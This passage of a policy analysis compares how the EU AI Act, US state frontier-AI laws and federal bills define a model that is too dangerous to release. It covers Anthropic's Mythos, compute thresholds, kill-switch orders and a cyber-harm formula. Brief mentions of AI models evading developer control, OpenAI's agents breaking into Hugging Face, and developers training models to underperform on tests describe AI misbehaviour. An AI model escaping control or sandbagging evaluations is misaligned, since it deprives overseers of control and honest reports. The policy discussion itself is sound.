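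CMS also raised the possibility that the Act would apply if someone outside the EU used the model to hack software inside the EU. One clause of the Act covers some cases in which people in the EU use the output of an AI system from elsewhere. But that clause concerns systems, which are products built on models, so it is a doubtful basis for a model developer's duties.

The Act might cover a developer even if it gave its model to nobody. The Commission's FAQ includes models that a company uses for internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others. If a developer withheld its best model but used it to run a service for European customers, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market.

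These definitions can leave a regulator with the least power over a model when its developer is most worried about it. The more dangerous a developer believes its model to be, the fewer people it will give the model to, and the easier it becomes to argue that the Act does not yet apply.

### How the Commission responded to Mythos

The Commission at first relied on Anthropic having signed the Code. On April 17, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Code obliged Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Mobile World Live, *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission*, 2026). That goes further than the Act, which applies only to models on the EU market, so the Commission could avoid deciding whether Mythos Preview was on that market.

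The duties for developers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. On May 6, 2026, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos. She said her office's analysis showed "significant capabilities", and was concerned that other models would soon have them too. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also quotes Regnier as saying that once the enforcement powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

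*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by May 12 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had not used its power to classify the model. OpenAI had offered the EU its own cyber model. Members of the European Parliament mostly complained about dependence on American decisions. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member, said that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said Anthropic may have left the EU out because it wanted only the best outside testers, and the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while the UK's institute had a proven record.

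Anthropic then decided to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1. The US export controls of June 12 stopped ENISA from joining. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version while ENISA was cut off. The Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). On July 1, the day after the controls ended, the Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

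ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Commission's powers had begun five weeks earlier, which may have encouraged Anthropic to grant access, although it had offered to do so in the spring and Washington had caused at least some of the delay. The access also makes it harder to argue that Mythos 5 is outside the Act, since an EU agency was using it in the EU. Lawyers could still dispute whether supplying a model to a public body for testing is a commercial activity.

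Europe's main policy response was to plan for access to such models. In July, the Commission launched an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which Sioli described as a blueprint for organising access, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Mythos plausibly made the plan more urgent, but it did not lead lawmakers to change the definition of systemic risk or the compute threshold, even though they were amending the Act at the time.

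### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

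On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their stricter duties. A classification based on a count of operations therefore affected developers within weeks, without anyone having to agree on how dangerous each model was.

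The Commission can also have a model taken off the market. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier said that "in extreme cases and where necessary" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents. Article 93 lets the Commission request such steps where "necessary and appropriate", but sets no level of capability or harm for a recall. The EU therefore uses an exact number to decide which developers have extra duties, but only this standard to decide when a model is too dangerous to stay on sale. Unlike the US Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic, a recall would follow a published procedure.

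The July 2026 amendments changed who supervises AI products more than how models are classified. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. It also calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. That spring, officials in the office reportedly considered it understaffed for a major crisis.

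### Who decides what counts as a systemic risk?

Critics argue that the Act is less exact than it looks because companies make the most important decisions. Carey, as summarised by Ansari, argues that making systemic risk the trigger for the strictest duties "institutionalises uncertainty" and leaves private companies to define the critical risks. The Code's tiers support this criticism, because the law requires a company to have a limit for cyber risk but lets the company propose the limit, test its own model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

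The regulator may also know only what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including where the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards.

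Defenders of the compute threshold reply that it is only meant to identify which developers the Commission should supervise, and that it does so before release, when nobody outside the company can test the model. The Commission can check the developer's figure against records of the chips and time used. Ansari describes a paper by Erben and colleagues as the most technically detailed defence of the threshold. The paper proposes ways to define, measure and update the figure, but leaves enforcement after training as an open problem. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for an initial screening but not enough on their own.

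The defence is convincing for classification. If the EU had relied only on "match or exceed", developers could have disputed which tests to use and which rival to compare against, and a cautious developer might have waited for the results before notifying. With the number, any dispute comes after notification, and the developer has to prove its case. But the defence does not address Carey's point about who sets the limits on risk once a model is in the category.

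In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others signed an open letter to EU leaders objecting that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. This would make it harder for a company to report a false score. It would not help the Commission decide whether the company had set its tier at the right score, unless officials also compared tiers across companies and rejected those that were too lax.

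## How do US state laws and bills in Congress put danger into words?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and all three define danger in almost the same words. They use exact numbers for deaths and damage, but each developer decides which capabilities could cause that much harm. None of the laws forbids a company to release a model that is too dangerous, but several bills in Congress would let the federal government block a model's release.

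California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Illinois followed California and New York in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled in significant part on those two states' laws.

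### One definition in three states

The table compares SB 53 with the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) as it left the state Senate.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
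| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Annual revenue for the heaviest duties | Above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic harm, in one incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
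| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could cause this harm in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

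This definition fits Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview badly, because whether the risk of a cyberattack counts as catastrophic depends partly on how closely the attackers would supervise the model. If a criminal gang directed the model closely, there would be human oversight, and the clause on expert-level help does not mention hacking, so the attack could cause $2 billion in damage and still fall outside the definition. If the gang gave the model a target and left it alone, the same attack would probably count.

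The laws also exclude information that people can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot qualify for this exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers, which is how Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June. This keeps the baseline from rising each time another company releases a more dangerous model.

### Exact coverage, company-made thresholds

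A developer's duties depend on its compute and revenue. Any developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A developer that also exceeds the revenue figure must publish a safety framework and comply with it, including its own capability thresholds.

This design gives companies that want to limit their legal risk a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards once a model can "significantly help" hackers, and another promises them once a model completes a certain simulated attack in five of ten attempts. Both release models that succeed six times in ten, without the safeguards. California's attorney general could prove the second company's violation from its test records. To penalise the first company, the attorney general would have to persuade a court of what "significantly" means.

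SB 53 contains some protection against this. A developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a model, so outsiders can see how it applied its own wording. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds, and the law does not require them to be measurable. A developer can also loosen a threshold, and because it has 30 days to explain the change, it can apparently release a model under the new threshold before explaining it.

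California's legislators paid more attention to precision in defining who is covered than in dealing with capability thresholds. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. According to the text in AGORA, the department must consider whether companies can tell early and easily that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law does not require a similar review of companies' capability thresholds.

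New York requires somewhat more. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations to carry out the law, and could perhaps use that power to specify how much detail is enough.

From 2028, Illinois requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, with no financial interest in the company, to report whether it has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish the report with any permitted redactions. This makes the framework harder to ignore, but if it promises safeguards against "severe" harm without defining the term, the auditor may have little basis for finding a violation.

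The penalties are also small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to need a framework.

### What became of New York's "unreasonable risk"

New York's legislature originally passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, either through a weapon or through a crime the model committed without meaningful human intervention. The bill did not define "unreasonable".

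This clause came close to making "too dangerous to release" a legal command. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, or for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. If a developer had announced that a model was too risky for the public and then released it without better safeguards, the attorney general could have used the announcement as evidence that the risk was unreasonable.

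The bill combined its vague ban with more exact duties about evidence. Developers had to describe their testing procedures in detail and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Another New York State Senate print of the bill also called for compliance requirements "with sufficient detail and specificity", which would have directly addressed the problem of vague frameworks. The version the legislature passed lacked that clause.

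Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) defended the ban because it would "provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public". The advocacy group also wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards. A court applying the ban would not have been limited to the thresholds a company had chosen, but a developer would have had to predict, before release, what a court would later consider unreasonable.

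The ban never took effect. The governor signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment with legislators, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. A large developer must still file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in New York, but the statement covers the developer's owners, addresses and contacts, not what its models can do.

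The amendment also changed which companies and harms the law covers. The original applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but New York replaced this with California's coverage test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final law covers more harms than the original, though it no longer forbids a developer to release a model that might cause them. The original counted harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it and the person's conduct was a foreseeable, "probable consequence" of those activities. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final law dropped this wording. A model now only has to "materially contribute" to the harm.

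### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion but changes which help counts as dangerous. It covers assistance "that is not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber weapon". A model that helped a closely supervised team of hackers could therefore meet the definition, although the bill does not define a cyber weapon.

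The federal bill also broadens the incidents that developers must report to include any loss of control over a model. The state laws include loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would be much easier to bring under the federal clause.

To address vague frameworks, the bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for them. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. Unlike an Illinois auditor, this organisation would judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company follows it.

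The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This has the form of a calculation, but the bill supplies none of the inputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings benefits worth $50 billion and could contribute to a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If officials value each life at $10 million and put the chance of the pandemic at one in 1,000, the expected harm is

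0.001 × 10,000,000 × $10 million = $100 billion

and the model fails. If they put the chance at one in 10,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and it passes. Experts could easily disagree about the chance by that much. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, a trade-off that a release warning usually leaves out.

Verification organisations would propose their own benchmarks and metrics when applying for a licence. This could produce measurable thresholds, but they might differ between organisations unless the Under Secretary set common requirements.

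The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The definition gives no time limit or probability, so "impending" could mean days or months. The bill is more exact about procedure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and that the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. An order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Commerce's first letter to Anthropic in June, which shut down Fable 5, included neither a factual explanation nor such conditions.

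The department would have to apply testing methods and include the results only if the Secretary had already published methods relevant to the decision. Those results would make the decision easier to check. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage a repeat of the June export controls, though officials could still claim to be acting for a different reason.

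The federal bill's coverage could narrow over time, because the Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Covering smaller, more efficient models would take another act of Congress. But the bill's spending test would cover some companies that the state framework requirements don't. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spent $2 billion on AI over three years and had $100 million in revenue last year would need a framework under the federal bill but not under the state laws, because its revenue is below $500 million.

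Under the federal bill, a developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons could delay its public report until a wider release, provided it gave the report to the Under Secretary. That would suit a restricted release to a few companies. The bill's rule against false statements is narrower than the one in California's SB 53. It applies to knowingly inaccurate statements in a model's transparency report, whereas SB 53 covers materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. An exaggerated warning in a blog post could therefore violate SB 53 but not this part of the federal bill.

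The federal text could replace the states' wording. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on an earlier draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to the July bill's summary, its clause on state law is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other proposals

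Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order.

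Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an emergency order depends on a "covered incident", which TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes as loss of control, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. This trigger is narrower than the description in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which said the bill targets models that the government "deems too dangerous". The bill's figures for deaths and damage are well below those in the state laws, but they apply to harm that has already happened, while a release warning concerns possible harm.

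The sponsors promised more than this trigger seems to allow. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Ted Lieu's office, they said the bill addressed the problems behind both the OpenAI break-in and the shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But Commerce acted against Fable 5 because of a way around its safeguards, not because the model had escaped control or caused known damage, so an order that requires an incident would probably not have been available. In the same announcement, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would allow action on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", which would be a lower threshold.

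An older Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, uses training compute rather than a definition of danger to decide which systems it covers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsor the bill, which was introduced in fall 2025, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test every system trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangerous behaviour, and developers that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

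Anthropic has also drafted a bill. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft followed a June policy essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its trigger uses nearly the same words as the FRONTIER Act, but that act would let the Secretary restrict a model first and defend the decision afterwards.

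| Proposal | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 training operations | Compulsory federal testing |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk", as found by the Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction of a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" | An order to slow or shut down a model |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk, as shown to a court | A block on the model |

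A proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would set public hazard levels. The state laws leave such levels to each company. With shared levels, officials could compare two developers' models on a common scale.

### Did release warnings shape the wording?

The main state definitions are older than the Mythos warning, so it cannot have influenced them. SB 53 became law more than six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and New York's governor signed the final RAISE text 11 days before the announcement. During the drafting of SB 53, amendments merged a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", into "catastrophic risk", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

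Illinois legislators had six weeks to respond to the Mythos announcement before a May 19 amendment to SB 315, but the amendment used California's definition of catastrophic risk without adding help with hacking (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, argued in general terms that AI was like the "Wild Wild West" and needed safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*). Mythos may have made legislators more willing to pass the bill, but it did not change how they described the danger.

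The words "cyber weapon" in the FRONTIER Act are better evidence of influence, because they extend the states' definition to the kind of help Anthropic had warned about. They are not proof, because the drafters could have taken the idea from officials. By July, Commerce had shut down Fable 5 and David Sacks had publicly called the bypassed model a cyber weapon. Jay Obernolte spoke of rapid progress and the need for "clear rules of the road" in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that the Hugging Face break-in could be the first in a series of escalating accidents (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

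Lieu and Moran linked their bill to Mythos most clearly. Their announcement said that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had hacking capabilities "so advanced" that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. The announcement cited the models' abilities and the government's response, not Anthropic's April statement. It also cited the OpenAI break-in, but the bill's text is stamped July 13, and Politico reported on July 23 that OpenAI had disclosed the break-in only days earlier. The disclosure therefore probably helped the sponsors promote a bill they had already drafted, while the June shutdown came early enough to have prompted the bill.

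## When is vague wording better than an exact threshold, and could a warning be made testable?

Vague wording works best for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. Once a good test exists and officials have many models to judge, an exact threshold is usually easier to apply and check. Good tests of some hacking skills now exist, so a developer could make a warning about hacking much more testable than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2.

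### The price of deciding in advance

As Kaplow argued, rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply. Writing a rule happens once, but a standard needs interpreting in every case, so standards suit rare decisions and rules suit frequent ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule for AI models costs $10 million to write and $50,000 to apply to each model, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply. The rule costs $9 million more at the start and saves $450,000 per model, so it pays for itself after 20 models. At the pace Frazier and Rozenshtein cited, six models in three months, 20 models would take ten months.

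The rule therefore saves money only if it stays useful for longer than ten months, which is far from certain. In about a year, the best models went from failing all of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking challenges to completing 73% of them. A legislature that had set its threshold at one completed challenge would soon have had to treat most leading models alike.

A rule can also lead to wrong decisions by covering cases it should leave out and missing cases it should cover. The EU's compute threshold can cover models with older, weaker designs and miss small, efficient ones. But some of these errors arise because the threshold is a single number. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when somebody decides its content. A rule could name a hacking test, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the passing score, and still settle everything in advance. It would track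 the danger better than a count of operations, but it would take longer to write and probably go out of date sooner.

### The case for vague wording

Discretion can cover dangers that a developer's written thresholds leave out. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview even though it had no threshold for hacking. A developer that acted only on its written thresholds could have released the same model to everyone.

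Some of this benefit comes from breadth rather than vagueness. Lanius describes an objection by the philosopher Roy Sorensen that most defences of vague law confuse the two. Lanius disagrees with Sorensen's conclusion that vagueness has no function in law, but the distinction is useful for AI. A law could require developers to report any incident in which a model contributed to more than 50 deaths, whatever the method. That rule would be broad and fairly exact, but it would come too late to stop a release. Officials who want to act before anyone is hurt have to predict the harm, and a test measures only the dangers that somebody thought to test for.

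In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a case for words such as "reasonable" and "excessive", which require a value judgment. He suggests that a law using such words may treat people as more intelligent than an exact rule does, because they have to think about what they are doing. For example, a developer that must avoid "unreasonable risk" has to look for dangers, rather than just run one test and check that the model succeeds fewer than five times in ten.

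Waldron also gives the objection that people who apply such a word to themselves may reach a different answer from the officials who enforce it. "Too dangerous" has this problem because two people could agree on the likelihood and size of the harm and still disagree about how much risk the model's benefits justify.

An exact threshold for biological weapons would be premature. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive one but found no test that is still hard for current models, has been validated by several groups, and covers the whole process from planning an attack to releasing a pathogen. Sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that nobody can check a forecast against experience.

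Anthropic has tested how much its models help experts write laboratory protocols. Scores rose 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, which was just short of a twofold warning level set in advance. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and two may be due to chance.

Vague wording did not work well for novel weapons either. Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that, on a literal reading of its threshold for these weapons, "many models already" gave "significant help". It rewrote the threshold the following month.

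People also argue that vague wording is harder to game, because a developer cannot aim for a score just below an unspecified threshold. The evidence for this is mostly theoretical, consisting of descriptions of how a developer could stay under a compute threshold or train a model to underperform. But a developer can also interpret vague wording in its own favour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached the High level for hacking in the company's own framework. OpenAI allegedly released it without some safeguards that critics thought the rating required, and the framework's wording was loose enough for both sides to claim support.

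### What vagueness costs

Companies cannot plan around a standard that nobody has explained. Two weeks after the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5, the Foundation for American Innovation complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Strong evidence supports this complaint. Commerce named no acceptable level of risk in its letters, and people briefed on the August framework said its main terms had no clear definition.

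The evidence of favouritism is weaker. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) contrasts the treatment of Fable 5 with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. Epoch AI's analysis casts doubt on that comparison, since it found GPT-5.5 less far ahead of trend than even Mythos Preview. Officials also soon asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Sexton's more modest point, that decisions based on relationships create "the appearance—if not the reality—of politicized decision-making", still holds. Even if officials had treated both companies fairly, they would struggle to prove it without a published threshold.

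Officials could reduce both drawbacks without writing a rule by publishing their decision and the reasons for it each time they apply the standard. After a few decisions, a developer could compare its new model with those that officials had allowed or restricted. Commerce's first letter to Anthropic gave no factual reasons, so developers could not use it for such a comparison.

### Constitutional objections in the United States

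US courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if it is too unclear for people to tell what it forbids, or if it invites officials to enforce it arbitrarily. Waldron (1994), in *Vagueness in law and language*, analyses the problems of meaning behind the doctrine.

This objection would have been stronger against New York's original ban on releasing models that create an "unreasonable risk" than against the order that shut down Fable 5. Commerce's letter specified two models and the kinds of access that needed a licence, so Anthropic knew what it had to do, though not why. The New York ban might still have survived, since American law relies on the word "reasonable" in many other places.

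A separate question is whether the First Amendment protects releasing a model as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the model's weights. They draw on a 1990s case in which the developer of an encryption program called Snuffle challenged a licensing requirement. A district court agreed that software could be speech. By Mark and Scher's account, the appeals court declined to extend this to object code, because object code instructs machines instead of communicating with people. Weights resemble object code in this respect. But the case is not binding precedent, and the question remains open.

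If releasing a model is speech, requiring a licence to release it would be a prior restraint, which is a government restriction on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing anyway, as an administrative prior restraint with procedures that protect developers. They expect courts to be much stricter if the government classifies AI research to prevent its publication. The government would then have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety, and a general warning about dangerous AI would be unlikely to meet that test.

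Precision matters under either approach. Mark and Scher think that whether courts leave a scheme in place will depend on how specific it is. They also conclude that agencies would need a new law from Congress and that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. A legislature therefore has reason to make the law specific enough to survive in court but flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

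Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though the legal status of weights is unclear. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, worries that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers protected expression. A release warning is a statement to the public, so a company has a stronger free speech claim when it publishes a warning than when it publishes weights. If officials penalised companies for their warnings, they would invite a free speech challenge.

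### Would a company warn if it expected a restriction?

A warning can bring a developer publicity because it advertises the model's power while sounding responsible. Critics accused the developers of both GPT-2 and Mythos Preview of seeking this publicity. The warnings attracted enormous coverage, and Anthropic's partners would later pay for access. Anthropic could therefore benefit from its warning, but that doesn't show it warned for that reason. It also gave up the revenue it would have earned from a public release. Vague wording makes the suspicion harder to settle, because nobody can show that a developer exaggerated a danger if the developer never measured it.

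If a warning is likely to bring restrictions, a developer has the opposite incentive and may say nothing, as Ben Murphy feared after the shutdown of Fable 5.

There is little sign so far that companies have stopped giving warnings, though nobody can count the ones they withheld. Amazon's report apparently triggered the June order, so Anthropic might have faced it even if it had said nothing in April. In August, after the shutdown, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. But silence would have been risky for OpenAI too, because it had already written a threshold that applied to Astra, and California law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

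A threshold based on test results would weaken both incentives. If every developer had to run the same test and report the score, a company could not avoid a restriction by keeping quiet. It would also gain less from a dramatic announcement, because anyone could compare the announcement with the score.

### Putting a price on hacking

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for hacking, which would apply to every company. They begin by estimating how much damage a model would add. In simplified form, the extra harm from one type of attack is

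extra harm = s × N × P × h

P and h are again the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average harm from a success. N now counts only the additional attempts a year that AI makes possible. The factor s adjusts for who has access to the model, and is 1 for access through a public online service. Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm for ten types of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and add up the results.

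One of the ten is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues assume that criminals make 50,000 attempts a year without AI and that a publicly available model at the level of Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000 attempts. They set the chance of success at 60% and the harm at $4 million, so the extra harm is

1 × 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

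The table gives their totals for all ten types of attack.

| Who has access | Value of s | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through an online service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

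The value of s varies by type of attacker. Vetting is supposed to stop almost all amateurs, but government hackers might pose as legitimate customers.

Unlike a bare warning, this calculation gives a reason for restricted release. The same model can be acceptable for vetted customers but unacceptable for the public. To show that restrictions would bring the harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to prove that they cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

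The results are only as reliable as the inputs, most of which Anterola and colleagues estimated themselves. They describe the values of s as "uncited author priors", and they chose the baseline figures for the ten types of attack so that the total would match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime.

Small changes to these inputs can reverse a conclusion. For the organised criminals who attack large companies, Anterola and colleagues set s at 0.009 under vetted access, which means that vetting removes 99.1% of the risk. If vetting removed only 95% (s = 0.05), the total for vetted customers would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion and exceed the $1 billion limit.

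The 60% chance of success is also doubtful. It comes from Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, which nobody was defending. Anterola and colleagues' second estimate, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, is 8.4%. With that figure, the extra harm in the ransomware example falls from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

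The formula also distinguishes poorly between dangerous models and weaker ones. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, because most of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. A limit of $1 billion would therefore restrict models far less capable than Mythos Preview. The estimate leaves out any help AI gives defenders, which Anterola and colleagues think is greatest against these common crimes.

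The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, but the comparison is loose because SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, while the formula adds up the damage from a year of mostly small incidents.

### A trigger that one success can set off

Anterola and colleagues base their lowest threshold on whether a model can complete the whole 32-step network attack, not on the dollar figures. They chose this test because no model released before 2026 had passed it, so the first completion would be a real change in ability. A model that crosses the threshold would need stronger safeguards, but its developer could still release it.

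A handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of rates reasonably compatible with the result. If a model succeeds in two of ten attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Under the proposed rule, a model crosses the threshold when the lower end of its interval is above zero.

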